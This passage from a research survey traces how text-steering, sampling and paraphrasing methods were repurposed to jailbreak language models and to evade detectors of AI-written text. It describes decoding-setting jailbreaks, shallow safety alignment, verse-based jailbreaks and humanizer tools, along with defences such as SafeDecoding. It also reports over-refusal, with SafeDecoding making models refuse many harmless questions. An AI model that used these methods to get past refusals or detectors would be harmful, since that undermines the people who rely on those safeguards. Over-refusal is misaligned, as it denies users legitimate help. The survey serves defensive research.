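P = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where z holds the logits of the large base model, z⁺ those of the expert and z⁻ those of the anti-expert. The number α sets the strength of the correction. If the expert and the anti-expert agree about a word, their scores cancel and the base model's score stands. This is why the method needs both. A model trained only on polite comments also picks up what online comments are usually about, and would pull every text in that direction. An anti-expert trained on rude comments from the same source has the same bias, and subtracting it removes most of what the two have in common.

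For example, a base model describing a meal might give "good" a score of 1, "plain" 2 and "bad" 0. An expert model trained on favourable reviews and an anti-expert trained on unfavourable ones score the same words. The expert's score minus the anti-expert's is 2 for "good", 0 for "plain" and −2 for "bad".

| Word | Base score | Expert minus anti-expert | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
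| good | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| plain | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| bad | 0 | −2 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.49 |

At α = 0, the base model writes "plain" two times out of three. At α = 1, the scores become 3, 2 and −2, and "good" becomes the most likely word. At α = −1, they become −1, 2 and 2, so "bad" is as likely as "plain" and "good" is very unlikely. The columns use the same three models and differ only in the sign and size of α.

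For detoxification, Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that human annotators had marked as toxic and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. They then had GPT-2 continue 10,000 harmless openings 25 times each, with and without DExperts. An automatic classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the openings with plain GPT-2 and for 12.8% with DExperts. In a smaller test, the rate with Plug and Play Language Models, the 2019 method, was 51.8%, almost the same as with plain GPT-2. DExperts made the text somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure, but human raters judged it as fluent as GPT-2's. The raters found a smaller difference in toxicity than the classifier did. When comparing two texts, they picked DExperts as the less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than they picked GPT-2.

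The small models did not need to generate good text, and the smallest pair worked slightly better than the largest, with a toxicity rate of 11.8%. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor were enough for a substantial effect. Liu and colleagues could even steer a version of GPT-3 that they reached only through OpenAI's paid interface. Using only the scores it returned for the 100 most probable tokens at each step, they cut the toxicity rate from 51.5% to 11.1%.

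The sentiment experiments used about 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative film reviews. Liu and colleagues chose openings that GPT-2 continued in a positive tone half the time. With α = 3.2 the share of positive continuations rose to 94%, and with α = −3.2 it fell to 4%. The method was less effective when the opening had the opposite sentiment to the target, making 36% of the continuations of negative openings positive, up from none. In human comparisons, making positive texts negative was easier than the reverse. In a rewriting trial, the method turned a sentence praising oat milk as tasty and good for the environment into one calling it toxic and bad for the environment.

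The original paper demonstrated steering in both directions, using a harmless quality as the target. The formula treats the "expert" and "anti-expert" models symmetrically, so swapping them has the same effect as changing the sign of α. The same holds for toxicity, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a remark on dual use. This kind of control has no built-in good direction, because the user sets the direction through the training data and the sign.

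### Why researchers studied sampling

DExperts also discards every token outside the base model's top-p set before adding the correction. Otherwise, the small models might raise the probability of an absurd word that the base model ranked near the bottom. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced this truncation as part of top-p, or nucleus, sampling.

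"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" reports that GPT-2 gave high scores to well-written text, but the highest-scoring texts were terrible. When the model continued a story about unicorns in the Andes using beam search, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full probability distribution instead produced nonsense about Bolivian cattle.

Holtzman and colleagues attributed the loops to a feedback effect in which each occurrence of a phrase raises the probability that the model assigns to another repetition. Human writing, by contrast, keeps including words that a model rates as somewhat improbable, because people avoid stating the obvious. A procedure that always searches for the most probable text will therefore fail to produce natural text. The researchers doubted, for this reason, that larger models trained in the usual way would solve the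 problem.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" attributes the nonsense in text sampled from a language model's full distribution to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability. If the tail holds only 1% of the probability at each step, a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of including at least one token from it, and one bad token can make the rest of the text incoherent.

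Researchers already had two ways to suppress the tail, low temperature and top-k sampling. A low temperature brings back the repetition. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, but no single number suits every context. A small k discards most of the hundreds of words that could reasonably follow "She went to the", while a large k admits unsuitable ones after "the United States of", which has hardly any reasonable continuations. Nucleus sampling instead fixes the total probability of the tokens it keeps, so their number grows and shrinks with the model's uncertainty.

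Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods by generating 5,000 passages with each. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, and argued that a good method should match the perplexity of human text rather than minimise perplexity. They also counted passages that ended in a loop and calculated HUSE, a score that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities and is higher when machine text is harder to tell from human text.

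| Method | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.3% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% | – |
| Beam search (16 candidates) | 1.5 | 28.9% | – |
| Sampling from the full list | 22.7 | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.7% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.8 | 0.3% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% | 0.97 |

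Nucleus sampling came closest to human text overall, though top-k with an unusually large k was nearly as close. The HUSE figures need some caution because Holtzman and colleagues mixed some of the full distribution back in for the methods that cut off its tail. They did this since the score breaks down when a method gives most words zero probability.

For several years, it was unclear why the cut-off works so well. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur in that place. A model's probabilities contain errors, so a token whose true probability is zero may still get a small positive one. A sufficiently high threshold removes all such tokens, along with some good ones. Finlayson and colleagues also designed a method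 that keeps more of the good ones.

The aim of this research was to generate prose that did not loop or ramble. It did not concern refusals, and GPT-2 had no safety training. But temperature and top-p became ordinary settings in software for running language models, and once models were trained for safety, the choice of the next token affected safety as well.

### Attacks on decoding, and what has changed

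According to *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that changing the decoding settings was enough to jailbreak many open-source models. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) reports another decoding-stage attack, which worked on open-weight models from several organisations.

Later that year, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this weakness arises because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers to a set of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers made the base model begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot",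 that rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary writing that text starting with an apology normally continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore produce good results on safety tests by changing little more than the opening of an answer.

A token-by-token comparison of the two models supported this. Their probabilities differed greatly at the start of a harmful answer and much less later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment. If safety depends on the first few tokens, anything that changes the choice of those tokens, including decoding settings, can disrupt the refusal.

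To counter these attacks, Qi and colleagues trained the model further on 256 examples they wrote in which an answer starts off harmful and then breaks off into a refusal. Human annotators would not naturally write such texts, which may be why ordinary training data lacks them. In half of the training cases the refusal came immediately, and in the other half it came after up to 100 tokens. To keep the model useful, they mixed in its own earlier answers to harmless requests. The success rate of attacks that alter decoding settings fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on the test set from the 2023 study, and from 54.9% to 11.3% on Qi and colleagues' own set of requests. General quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

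These results show that the vulnerability could be fixed in one model from 2023, but not that developers have fixed it in all models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow and lists decoding settings among the ways to exploit this. It proposes a different fix, in which the model first writes a short assessment of the request, ending with a decision that governs the answer. The safety of the answer then no longer depends on the model opening with an apology.

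The 2023 finding was about open-source models and remains most relevant to them, because companies that run their own models can restrict decoding settings and add other safeguards.

### The same arithmetic in defence

Xu and colleagues mention the finding about decoding settings only in passing, because their paper uses decoding to stop jailbreaks. They noticed that when a jailbreak succeeds, words that would open a refusal are usually still among the model's most probable next tokens, though not at the top. A defender could therefore raise their probability.

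SafeDecoding does this with a second copy of the model, again an expert. To make it, Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful requests, had the model answer them, kept the answers that were proper refusals and fine-tuned the copy on these. During use, both versions calculate probabilities for the next token. The method keeps only tokens that rank high with both, and rescores them:

P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

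where p is the original model's probability and p′ the expert's. Suppose that under a jailbreak the original gives "Sure" 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.10 and 0.75. With α = 3, the value that Xu and colleagues used, "Sure" gets 0.80 + 3 × (−0.70) = −1.30 and "Sorry" gets 0.05 + 3 × 0.70 = 2.15. These are no longer probabilities and need rescaling before anyone can sample from them, but "Sorry" clearly wins. For a harmless question the two versions should largely agree, in which case the bracket is close to zero and the answer stays as it was.

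This is nearly the DExperts formula, except that the original model takes the place of the anti-expert and the calculation uses probabilities instead of logits. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) describes SafeDecoding as "model arithmetic" and cites DExperts as an example of the approach. The defence also relies on the shallowness that made the attacks possible. It corrects only the first two tokens of an answer and then lets the original model continue alone, which saves time and interferes less with harmless answers.

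Six kinds of jailbreak succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time on Vicuna, a model with weak safety training. With SafeDecoding, they succeeded between 0% and 9% of the time. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10, and answers took 7% longer. Xu and colleagues also report that in 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then complied. They call this rare, but it is about one response in eight, and it is what one would expect if the correction stops after two tokens.

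Later tests, however, found that SafeDecoding made models refuse more harmless questions. Wang, Zhu and Cheng gave a Llama-2 model harmless questions that sound dangerous. It refused 20.0% of them without a defence and 28.4% with SafeDecoding. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, report a much larger effect on a similar model. It refused one of 500 ordinary exam questions without a defence and 393 with SafeDecoding.

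The gap between these figures probably comes partly from how the researchers counted refusals. Lee and colleagues used a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. When Wang, Zhu and Cheng counted in a similar way, SafeDecoding's rate of wrong refusals rose from 28.4% to 65.6%. Many answers evidently contained an apology without being refusals, and the figure of 393 may be inflated for the same reason. Even so, both groups found that the defence makes a model more hesitant with innocent users, an effect that Xu and colleagues' tests of general helpfulness had hardly detected.

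Wang, Zhu and Cheng tried to solve this by varying the strength of the correction with the request. Their expert is a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained to refuse even after a bad start. It drafts a few tokens ahead and the large model checks them, which is a known way to speed up generation. If the large model accepts most of the drafts, the request is probably harmless, and the method prioritises usefulness. If it rejects many, something is probably wrong, and the method uses more of the expert's word choices. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, wrong refusals stayed almost level at 20.8%. The 13-billion-parameter version answered 29% faster than it did without any defence, but its score on school maths problems dropped from 32.3% to 26.5% because the small expert is bad at maths.

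LADE, a defence by Lee and colleagues, uses next-token probabilities to detect harmful requests rather than to steer the model's output. It calculates the probabilities for the first token of an answer and compares them with the pattern that known harmful requests produce. If they are too similar, LADE blocks the request before the model writes anything. The comparison uses the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between harmful and harmless requests, many of which are not refusal words. LADE gave the best balance of safety and usefulness on six of eight models, and the tokens chosen with one model also worked for others.

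Other defences have also moved away from mixing models. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) replaces "complex logit arithmetic" with a single token that triggers the refusal behaviour a model learned in training. *TrajGuard* (2026) dispenses with the extra safety model and monitors the original model's internal activity while it writes. Such work treats SafeDecoding as the first of a family of methods, which researchers still use for comparison. *TERM* (2026), for example, tests its defence against two methods from 2024 that contrast a model with itself under different instructions. ROSE makes the model safer by adding an instruction that brings out bad answers and then subtracting the result. Self-CD reduces needless refusals by comparing the model with and without an instruction that stresses safety. The technique therefore has legitimate uses both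 for making a model refuse more and for making it refuse less.

### What carried over

The adaptation of COLD reused more of its source method than the others did. Guo and colleagues kept the energy function, the soft sequence and the noisy updates, and they credit these to the original. They had to add a new goal, success against a safety-trained model, which no function in the 2022 paper expressed. COLD's designers had deliberately left room for new goals by letting it accept any differentiable function. The adaptation still took a research project, and like the original it required access to a model's inner workings.

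Decoding settings were almost the reverse case, because temperature and similar controls carried over unchanged and the new element was the discovery that safety training had not covered them. Like an unchanged paraphraser that a researcher makes part of a published evasion method, this case meets the definition of repurposing. It does so only barely, because anyone who runs a downloaded model has to choose decoding settings anyway.

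DExperts has a clear connection with defence. Xu and colleagues kept its subtraction of one model from another, but they had to add an expert trained on refusals, limit the method to the first two tokens, and require both models to rank a word highly. Its influence on attacks is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues, who developed DExperts, took the idea of multiplying several models' probabilities together from work published in 2002, and other groups were steering text with small helper models at about the same time as DExperts. A similar formula in an attack would therefore not by itself show that the attack drew on DExperts.

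## Paraphrasing and style transfer

Unlike decoding methods, which shape a text while a model writes it, paraphrasing and style transfer change a text that already exists. They therefore work on any model's output without access to the model, as well as on human writing and on requests that a user is about to send. Their history fits the pattern of benign methods later repurposed for attacks less closely than COLD's does, because some early work already had adversarial aims.

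### Steering a sentence's structure

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, built a model that paraphrases a sentence to fit a target structure. Given "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" and a structure that opens with a prepositional phrase, the model produced "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

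Such a model needs a huge number of sentence pairs that share a meaning but differ in structure. Two of the four researchers, John Wieting and Kevin Gimpel, had already produced more than 50 million pairs by back-translation. They took English sentences that had Czech translations and used a program to translate the Czech back into English. The result seldom matches the original word for word, so it can serve as a paraphrase.

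Next, a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, analysed both sentences of each pair. For "She drove home", it finds a sentence made up of a noun phrase ("She") and a verb phrase ("drove home"), each with parts of its own. If s₁ is the original sentence, s₂ its paraphrase and p₂ the structure of the paraphrase, the model trains on

(s₁, p₂) → s₂

During training, the model receives the structure of the target sentence p₂ as input, so it learns to follow whatever structure it is given. The data needs no hand labeling because its sentences already vary in structure, and a parser can identify that variation. After training, the user replaces p₂'s structure with one of their choice.

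The model writes one word at a time. Its internal state at step t is

hₜ = LSTM([wₜ₋₁; aₜ; zₜ])

where LSTM is an older type of neural network for sequences, wₜ₋₁ is the previous word, aₜ is a weighted summary of the source sentence and zₜ is a weighted summary of the target structure. The weights shift from word to word, so the part of the structure that matters at that point counts most. Writing out a complete structure is tedious, so the user supplies only its top two levels, called a template, and a second network fills in the rest.

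Crowdworkers rated 62.3% of the outputs as grammatical paraphrases, against 65.0% for plain back-translation, so controlling the structure reduced quality only slightly. But the control was fairly loose. The output matched the target template 51.6% of the time when the second network supplied the structure, and 64.5% when the model received the full correct structure. Plain back-translation, which is given no target, matched it 11.1% of the time.

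Iyyer and colleagues wanted these paraphrases partly as adversarial examples, to expose models whose predictions change when only the sentence structure changes. They tested a classifier of film reviews and a model that classifies how two sentences relate, neither of which is a safeguard. They called a correctly classified example broken if the prediction changed for any of its paraphrases. Adding paraphrases to the training data cut the share of broken examples from 41.8% to 31.4% for reviews and from 33.8% to 19.8% for sentence pairs, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. But the test used the same templates as the training, so the results are weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of rewording. Crowdworkers also found that the original label no longer fit about 23% of the adversarial paraphrases, and in those cases the classifier's changed prediction may have been correct.

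### Style transfer as paraphrasing

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, describe more ordinary uses of style transfer: writing assistance, text simplification, data augmentation and hiding an author's identity. All of these require the text to keep its meaning. Much of the earlier work did not meet that requirement. It treated turning a favourable review into an unfavourable one as a change of style. When human raters checked two leading systems on a formality task, they accepted fewer than a quarter of the outputs as paraphrases of the input.

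The practical obstacle is a lack of examples. There are millions of tweets and a good deal of Shakespeare, but hardly any sentences that exist in both styles. The researchers' system, STRAP (Style Transfer via Paraphrasing), gets round this in three steps:

1. A general paraphraser rewrites each sentence x from a collection in one style. The rewritten sentence, z = f(x), keeps the content but loses much of the style.
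2. A second model, the inverse paraphraser g, learns to recover x from z. Since z is fairly neutral, g has to learn to put the style back. Each style gets its own g.
3. To restyle a new sentence s, the system strips it with f and then applies the g for the target style, which gives g(f(s)).

With the Shakespeare model, the tweet "yall kissing before marriage?" came out as "And you kiss'd before your nuptial?"

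The first step works only if the paraphraser changes sentences a lot. Krishna and colleagues therefore removed pairs from the same 50 million back-translated pairs if the two sentences shared too many words, kept them in much the same order or differed in meaning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the remaining 75,000 or so. To test the effect, they trained a classifier to tell eleven styles apart, including the Bible, song lyrics and James Joyce. It correctly identified the style of 88.9% of the original sentences, but only 42.5% after paraphrasing. Skipping the paraphrasing step when restyling new sentences made the system much worse at reaching the target style, and accuracy on the formality task fell from 67.7% to 27.5%.

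They also found a serious flaw in one way of measuring success. Of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed, only five combined the scores for style, meaning and fluency into a single figure, and some of those averaged each score over the whole test set before combining them. Imagine a program that copies half its inputs unchanged and answers the rest with random lines of Shakespeare. The copies are perfect on meaning and useless on style, and the random lines are the reverse, so the program averages about 50% on both without restyling a single sentence. Krishna and colleagues proposed multiplying the scores for each sentence first:

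J = (1/N) Σₓ ACC(x) · SIM(x) · FL(x)

Here N is the number of test sentences, ACC is 1 if a classifier recognises the target style and 0 otherwise, FL is the equivalent score for fluency, and SIM measures similarity of meaning. The copying program now scores close to zero because each of its outputs fails on at least one of these three measures. The table gives both scores, as percentages, for a copying program, two leading systems (UNMT and DLSM), STRAP and human-written references.

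| System | Formality, old score | Formality, J | Shakespeare, old score | Shakespeare, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random line | 58.9 | 7.3 | 51.6 | 4.1 |
| UNMT | 58.7 | 20.0 | 50.8 | 14.6 |
| DLSM | 58.5 | 18.6 | 53.5 | 16.3 |
| STRAP | 76.3 | 45.5 | 70.1 | 34.7 |
| Human references | 94.2 | 83.8 | 89.4 | 70.5 |

On the old score, a program that did no style transfer beat both leading systems on formality. STRAP kept its lead when people judged meaning and fluency, scoring 41.3 against DLSM's 10.0 on formality and 47.3 against 9.3 on Shakespeare. But it was far from reliable, with a J of only 20.7 across all eleven styles, and some of its mistakes were basic. It treated "importuned" as related to imports, and it turned a machine made of little straws of carbon into a machine made of straw.

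A year later, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used STRAP to attack text classifiers, including one that detects hate speech. They name STRAP as their style component, so this is a clear case of repurposing. They add that in theory any style transfer model would have worked, so STRAP may have saved them some effort without making the attack possible. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) lists several similar later attacks and notes that adding adversarial examples to training data has made models more robust. It also finds surprisingly few uses of style transfer for ordinary data augmentation, one of the benefits that researchers had promised.

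### DIPPER and the retrieval defence

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built DIPPER to test how well detectors of AI-written text handle rewording. The 11-billion-parameter model rewrites whole paragraphs using the surrounding text as context, and lets the user set how much the wording and order should change.

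The control works like the one Iyyer and colleagues used in 2018, with a measure of difference in place of the parser's output. The training pairs were matching paragraphs from different English translations of the same foreign novels. A program measured how much each pair differed and added the figure to the input, and the model learned to link the figure to the amount of change. Three English teachers and editors rated samples of the results, and in about 82% of their ratings they judged the paraphrase "nearly" or "approximately" equivalent to the original.

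Most of the detectors the group tested recognised considerably less machine-written text once DIPPER had reworded it, and watermarks held up best.

The same paper proposes a defence. The company that runs a model stores everything the model writes. When a teacher submits an essay, the company turns it into a vector **y′**, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares it with the vectors **y**₁ … **y**ₙ of all stored outputs:

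score = maxᵢ (**y′** · **y**ᵢ) / (|**y′**| |**y**ᵢ|)

An exact copy scores 1, and the service reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches heavier rewording but flags more human writing that happens to resemble something in the store.

Krishna and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of human passages were wrongly flagged. When the defence searched 3,000 stored answers from a model, it found between 96% and 98% of that model's most heavily reworded answers. The best search method was BM25, a standard search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. It outperformed the method that compares meanings, probably because names and technical terms tend to survive a paraphrase.

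An archive of three thousand answers is tiny, so they repeated the test with up to 15 million passages. As the archive grew from one million passages to 15 million, detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages in the style of novels and from 90.0% to 80.4% for passages in the style of Wikipedia. By their conservative estimate, a popular service would add almost two billion entries a year, more than a hundred times their largest test, and the Wikipedia figures give some reason to worry that detection would fall further at that size. When passages were only 20 tokens long, the search found less than a quarter of the reworded ones, and it needed about 50 tokens to work well.

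Storing and searching ChatGPT's output looked manageable. ChatGPT had about two billion visits a month in 2023. At 500 tokens per visit, that is a trillion tokens a month, or roughly five terabytes of text. One search of 15 million entries took a second on a laptop-class processor, so one search of a month's output would take about 130 seconds, and a company can split the work across many machines.

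The limits are harder to fix. Each company can search only its own archive, and people who run a downloaded model leave no record to search. If a model recites the Gettysburg Address, Lincoln's words enter the archive and the service would then attribute them to the model, so Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data as well. Anyone who can query the archive can also probe what other customers have generated. They would therefore restrict the service to trusted users such as teachers, answer only yes or no, and limit the number of queries. They also argue that detection could justify overriding a customer's request for deletion under European data protection law, which is a bold claim for a service whose main purpose is to catch cheating.

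*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), which appeared in the same month, also used paraphrasers against detectors, and a later version reports that repeated paraphrasing weakens the retrieval defence as well. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reasonably questions whether the text keeps its original meaning after several rounds. If it doesn't, the search was right to find no match, and the student's essay has drifted off the subject.

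The two groups also disagreed about theory. The theoretical limit on detection assumes that the detector has only the text. Krishna and colleagues reply that retrieval uses a record of what the model wrote, so it would work even if machine prose were indistinguishable from human prose. That seems correct, but retrieval can only show whether one company's model produced something very similar, so a negative result doesn't rule out other models.

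### The same people throughout

Mohit Iyyer and John Wieting worked on the 2018, 2020 and 2023 papers, and Kalpesh Krishna led the last two. The group moved from adversarial examples to style transfer, then returned to adversarial work by testing detectors, so this is not a case of outsiders turning a harmless tool into a weapon. The 2021 attack on classifiers fits that description much better.

DIPPER's measure of word order also appears in the 2020 paper, and its training used a similarity measure that Wieting had helped develop. But its base model and data differed from STRAP's, so DIPPER as a whole is not a repurposed STRAP. The clearest repurposing in DIPPER is its use of parallel translations of novels. Four of DIPPER's five creators had helped Katherine Thai assemble these translations for a 2022 study of machine translation of literature, and they were later used to train DIPPER to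 get past detectors.

As with COLD, people who had built the original method were among the first to examine what it could do to a safeguard, and here they also supplied a defence. Because they were well placed to do this work, it is little evidence of how easily a stranger could have done the same. However, the second group used off-the-shelf paraphrasers, which suggests that it was not very hard.

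### Form and meaning

All of these methods change the choice and order of words while keeping the meaning roughly constant. Safeguards are vulnerable to this because they learn from examples in which particular wordings and meanings occur together. A classifier whose hate speech examples are mostly crude can do well by learning the crude words.

A detector that sees only the text has to rely almost entirely on how it is worded, since a person and a model can both explain photosynthesis correctly. Watermarks are the simplest example. Suppose a watermark makes a model favor tokens on a "green list" that contains half the vocabulary. A human passage of 200 tokens then contains about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A watermarked passage with 140 green tokens is 5.7 standard deviations above that average, which practically never happens by chance. If someone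 rewords 60% of the passage without regard to the list, about half of the new tokens will still be green, and the expected count falls to 116. That is 2.3 standard deviations above the average, a level that about one human passage in a hundred reaches. In a text four times as long, the count after the same rewording would be 4.5 standard deviations above the average, which is still strong evidence of a watermark. Watermarks can therefore survive a good deal of rewording in a long report but fail in a short answer.

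Whether a request is harmful depends on what it asks for, so its phrasing should not affect whether a model refuses it. But models learn to read almost every kind of writing from enormous collections of text, and they learn to refuse from a much smaller and more uniform set of examples. They can therefore understand harmful requests in styles that their refusal training does not cover. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, found that harmful requests in verse got past the refusals of 25 models from nine developers more often than the same requests in prose. Developers have strengthened their safeguards since then, so the success rates measured in 2025 do not apply to current systems.

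Better training can in principle make refusals depend more on meaning and less on form, for instance by including more styles or by judging the answer instead of the request. A text-only detector cannot be fixed this way, because form is its main evidence.

### Humanizer services

Outside research, companies sell "humanizers", services that reword AI-written text so that detectors classify it as human writing. *Triospect* (2026), a paper on a new detector, lists 16 of them. One of the larger vendors, Undetectable AI, advertises more than 22 million users and refunds the fee if a detector flags the result, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). The user figure is a marketing claim and may include people who came for the detector the company also offers. Scribbr likewise offers students an AI detector on the same website as its *AI Humanizer*.

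Students are the most visible customers. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) reports that large technology companies and small start-ups promote such tools to them on social media. The public humanizer benchmark also includes marketing copy, business e-mails and news articles, so the market probably extends beyond schools.

It is hard to tell how much these services draw on published research. A vendor can build one on any capable language model, and in 2023 Krishna and colleagues already found that GPT-3.5 paraphrased about as well as DIPPER, though it was harder to control. Nobody can show that a service repurposed a particular paper unless the vendor discloses its methods.

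The services are also less faithful to the original text than customers may assume. In October 2026, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked whether 11 commercial humanizers preserved specific details for *Humanized but Still True?*. Depending on the tool, 35% to 65% of the documents containing numbers, names or quoted phrases had at least one changed or dropped. Much of this was rewording inside quotation marks, which was often harmless because the phrases were sample lines or rhetorical questions. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%, with ten of the 11 tools at 20% or more.

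With 20 eligible documents per tool, the differences between individual tools mean little, but the overall pattern is clear enough. The usual similarity measures hardly detect factual changes, because a report that changes 1,900 to 1,600 still looks almost identical in meaning. Wang and colleagues found no reliable sign that tools that evaded detectors better also lost more facts (correlation −0.46, confidence interval −0.65 to 0.08).

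### Detectors in 2026

Studies of detectors reach very different conclusions. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared four detectors and found that Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives and stayed reliable after a humanizer reworked the text. A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reported that Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of the research abstracts that Undetectable AI had rewritten. Yet in the October 2026 benchmark that Wang and colleagues analysed, seven commercial detectors rated Undetectable AI's output only 13% likely to be human on average, the lowest score among the 11 tools.

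These results do not necessarily conflict, because the texts, detectors and software versions all differed. Detector and humanizer makers also update their products constantly, so a detector's published accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will detect text from next month's humanizers, and a vendor's guarantee is about as unreliable.

Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 92 passages by US federal agencies. Each passage had a human version, an AI rewrite in deliberately stereotyped AI prose, and versions of that rewrite made by a freely downloadable humanizer. Because the versions of a passage cover the same content, a detector cannot succeed by recognising the topic. The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a random machine version above a random human one, where guessing scores 0.5.

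| Detector | AI rewrites | Humanized versions |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, a general-purpose decision model | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| RADAR, trained against a paraphraser | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa classifier from the GPT-2 era | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars rely on machine text being more predictable than human text. That assumption seems to fail for at least some current prose, because on rewrites by models from 2026 they did worse than guessing, scoring 0.37 and 0.39. Jev was not built for this task and was simply asked who had produced the text. It did best by a wide margin, but at its default setting it labeled 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

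At a stricter setting that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, Jev caught 57% of the humanized texts. Suppose 20 of 200 essays are humanized and the rest are honest. The detector would catch about 11 of the 20 and wrongly flag 9 honest essays, so a flag on its own would be correct only slightly more than half the time.

False flags have been a problem for universities that use AI detectors. Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February 2026, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). Its detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and the university estimated that, at a 1% error rate, almost 1,500 of the flags were false. A third of the AI cases before its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. Yale and Vanderbilt have switched off the detector in Turnitin, a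 widely used plagiarism checker. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that the underlying problem is what schools choose to measure.

### Writing help and anonymity

Much rewriting is honest. For example, a paraphraser can help a chemist who writes English as a second language fix awkward sentences without changing sound results. Krishna and colleagues had this kind of writing assistance in mind in 2020. For such an author, a changed number is worse than a clumsy phrase, so the errors in commercial humanizers hurt honest users most. These errors are largely avoidable. The downloadable humanizer that Wang and colleagues tested kept at least 97% of numbers and names, although it too reworded most quotations.

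Detectors treat this kind of help inconsistently. Wang and colleagues cite a result from *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of matched human and machine texts, in which two detectors flagged 91% to 94% of text that a model had written outright but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. The low rate is a detection failure, but it is the right outcome for the chemist, since the ideas and the argument were the author's own. Whether such text counts as AI-written depends on a school's or journal's rules, so no detector can settle it. Some people may also use a humanizer on prose they wrote entirely themselves because they fear a false accusation.

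Dissidents and whistleblowers who hide their authorship can have far more at stake than a grade. In the 2020 experiment, paraphrasing cut a style classifier's accuracy from 88.9% to 42.5%, but retraining the classifier on paraphrased text raised it to 65.8%. An investigator who suspects paraphrasing can therefore recover part of the style information it hid. These figures are only a rough guide to how much paraphrasing can hide, and they don't measure anyone's anonymity, because telling the Bible from tweets is much easier than telling two journalists apart. Sources can also reveal their identity through what they know, even if paraphrasing hides their style.

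Under the retrieval defence, a dissident who disguises a text with a commercial model would leave a copy in the company's archive, where a search could match it to the published version and perhaps to an account. Both dissidents and cheating students can avoid that risk by running a downloaded paraphraser on their own computers.

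## Could the original authors have foreseen it

People who had built COLD and the paraphrasing models were among the first to try them against safeguards. They might therefore have seen the danger when they published the original methods, and changing a paper at that point costs little. Afterwards, every developer of a chatbot or a detector has to deal with the result. This argument for acting at the source depends on three premises:

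1. Someone can see the harmful use when the authors write the paper.
2. Authors or reviewers can name that use specifically enough to do something about it.
3. Naming it changes what the authors release.

All three have to hold in the same case. Authors can't tell what to change from a vague worry, and even a precise warning achieves little if they release the same code anyway.

### What the authors wrote, and what followed

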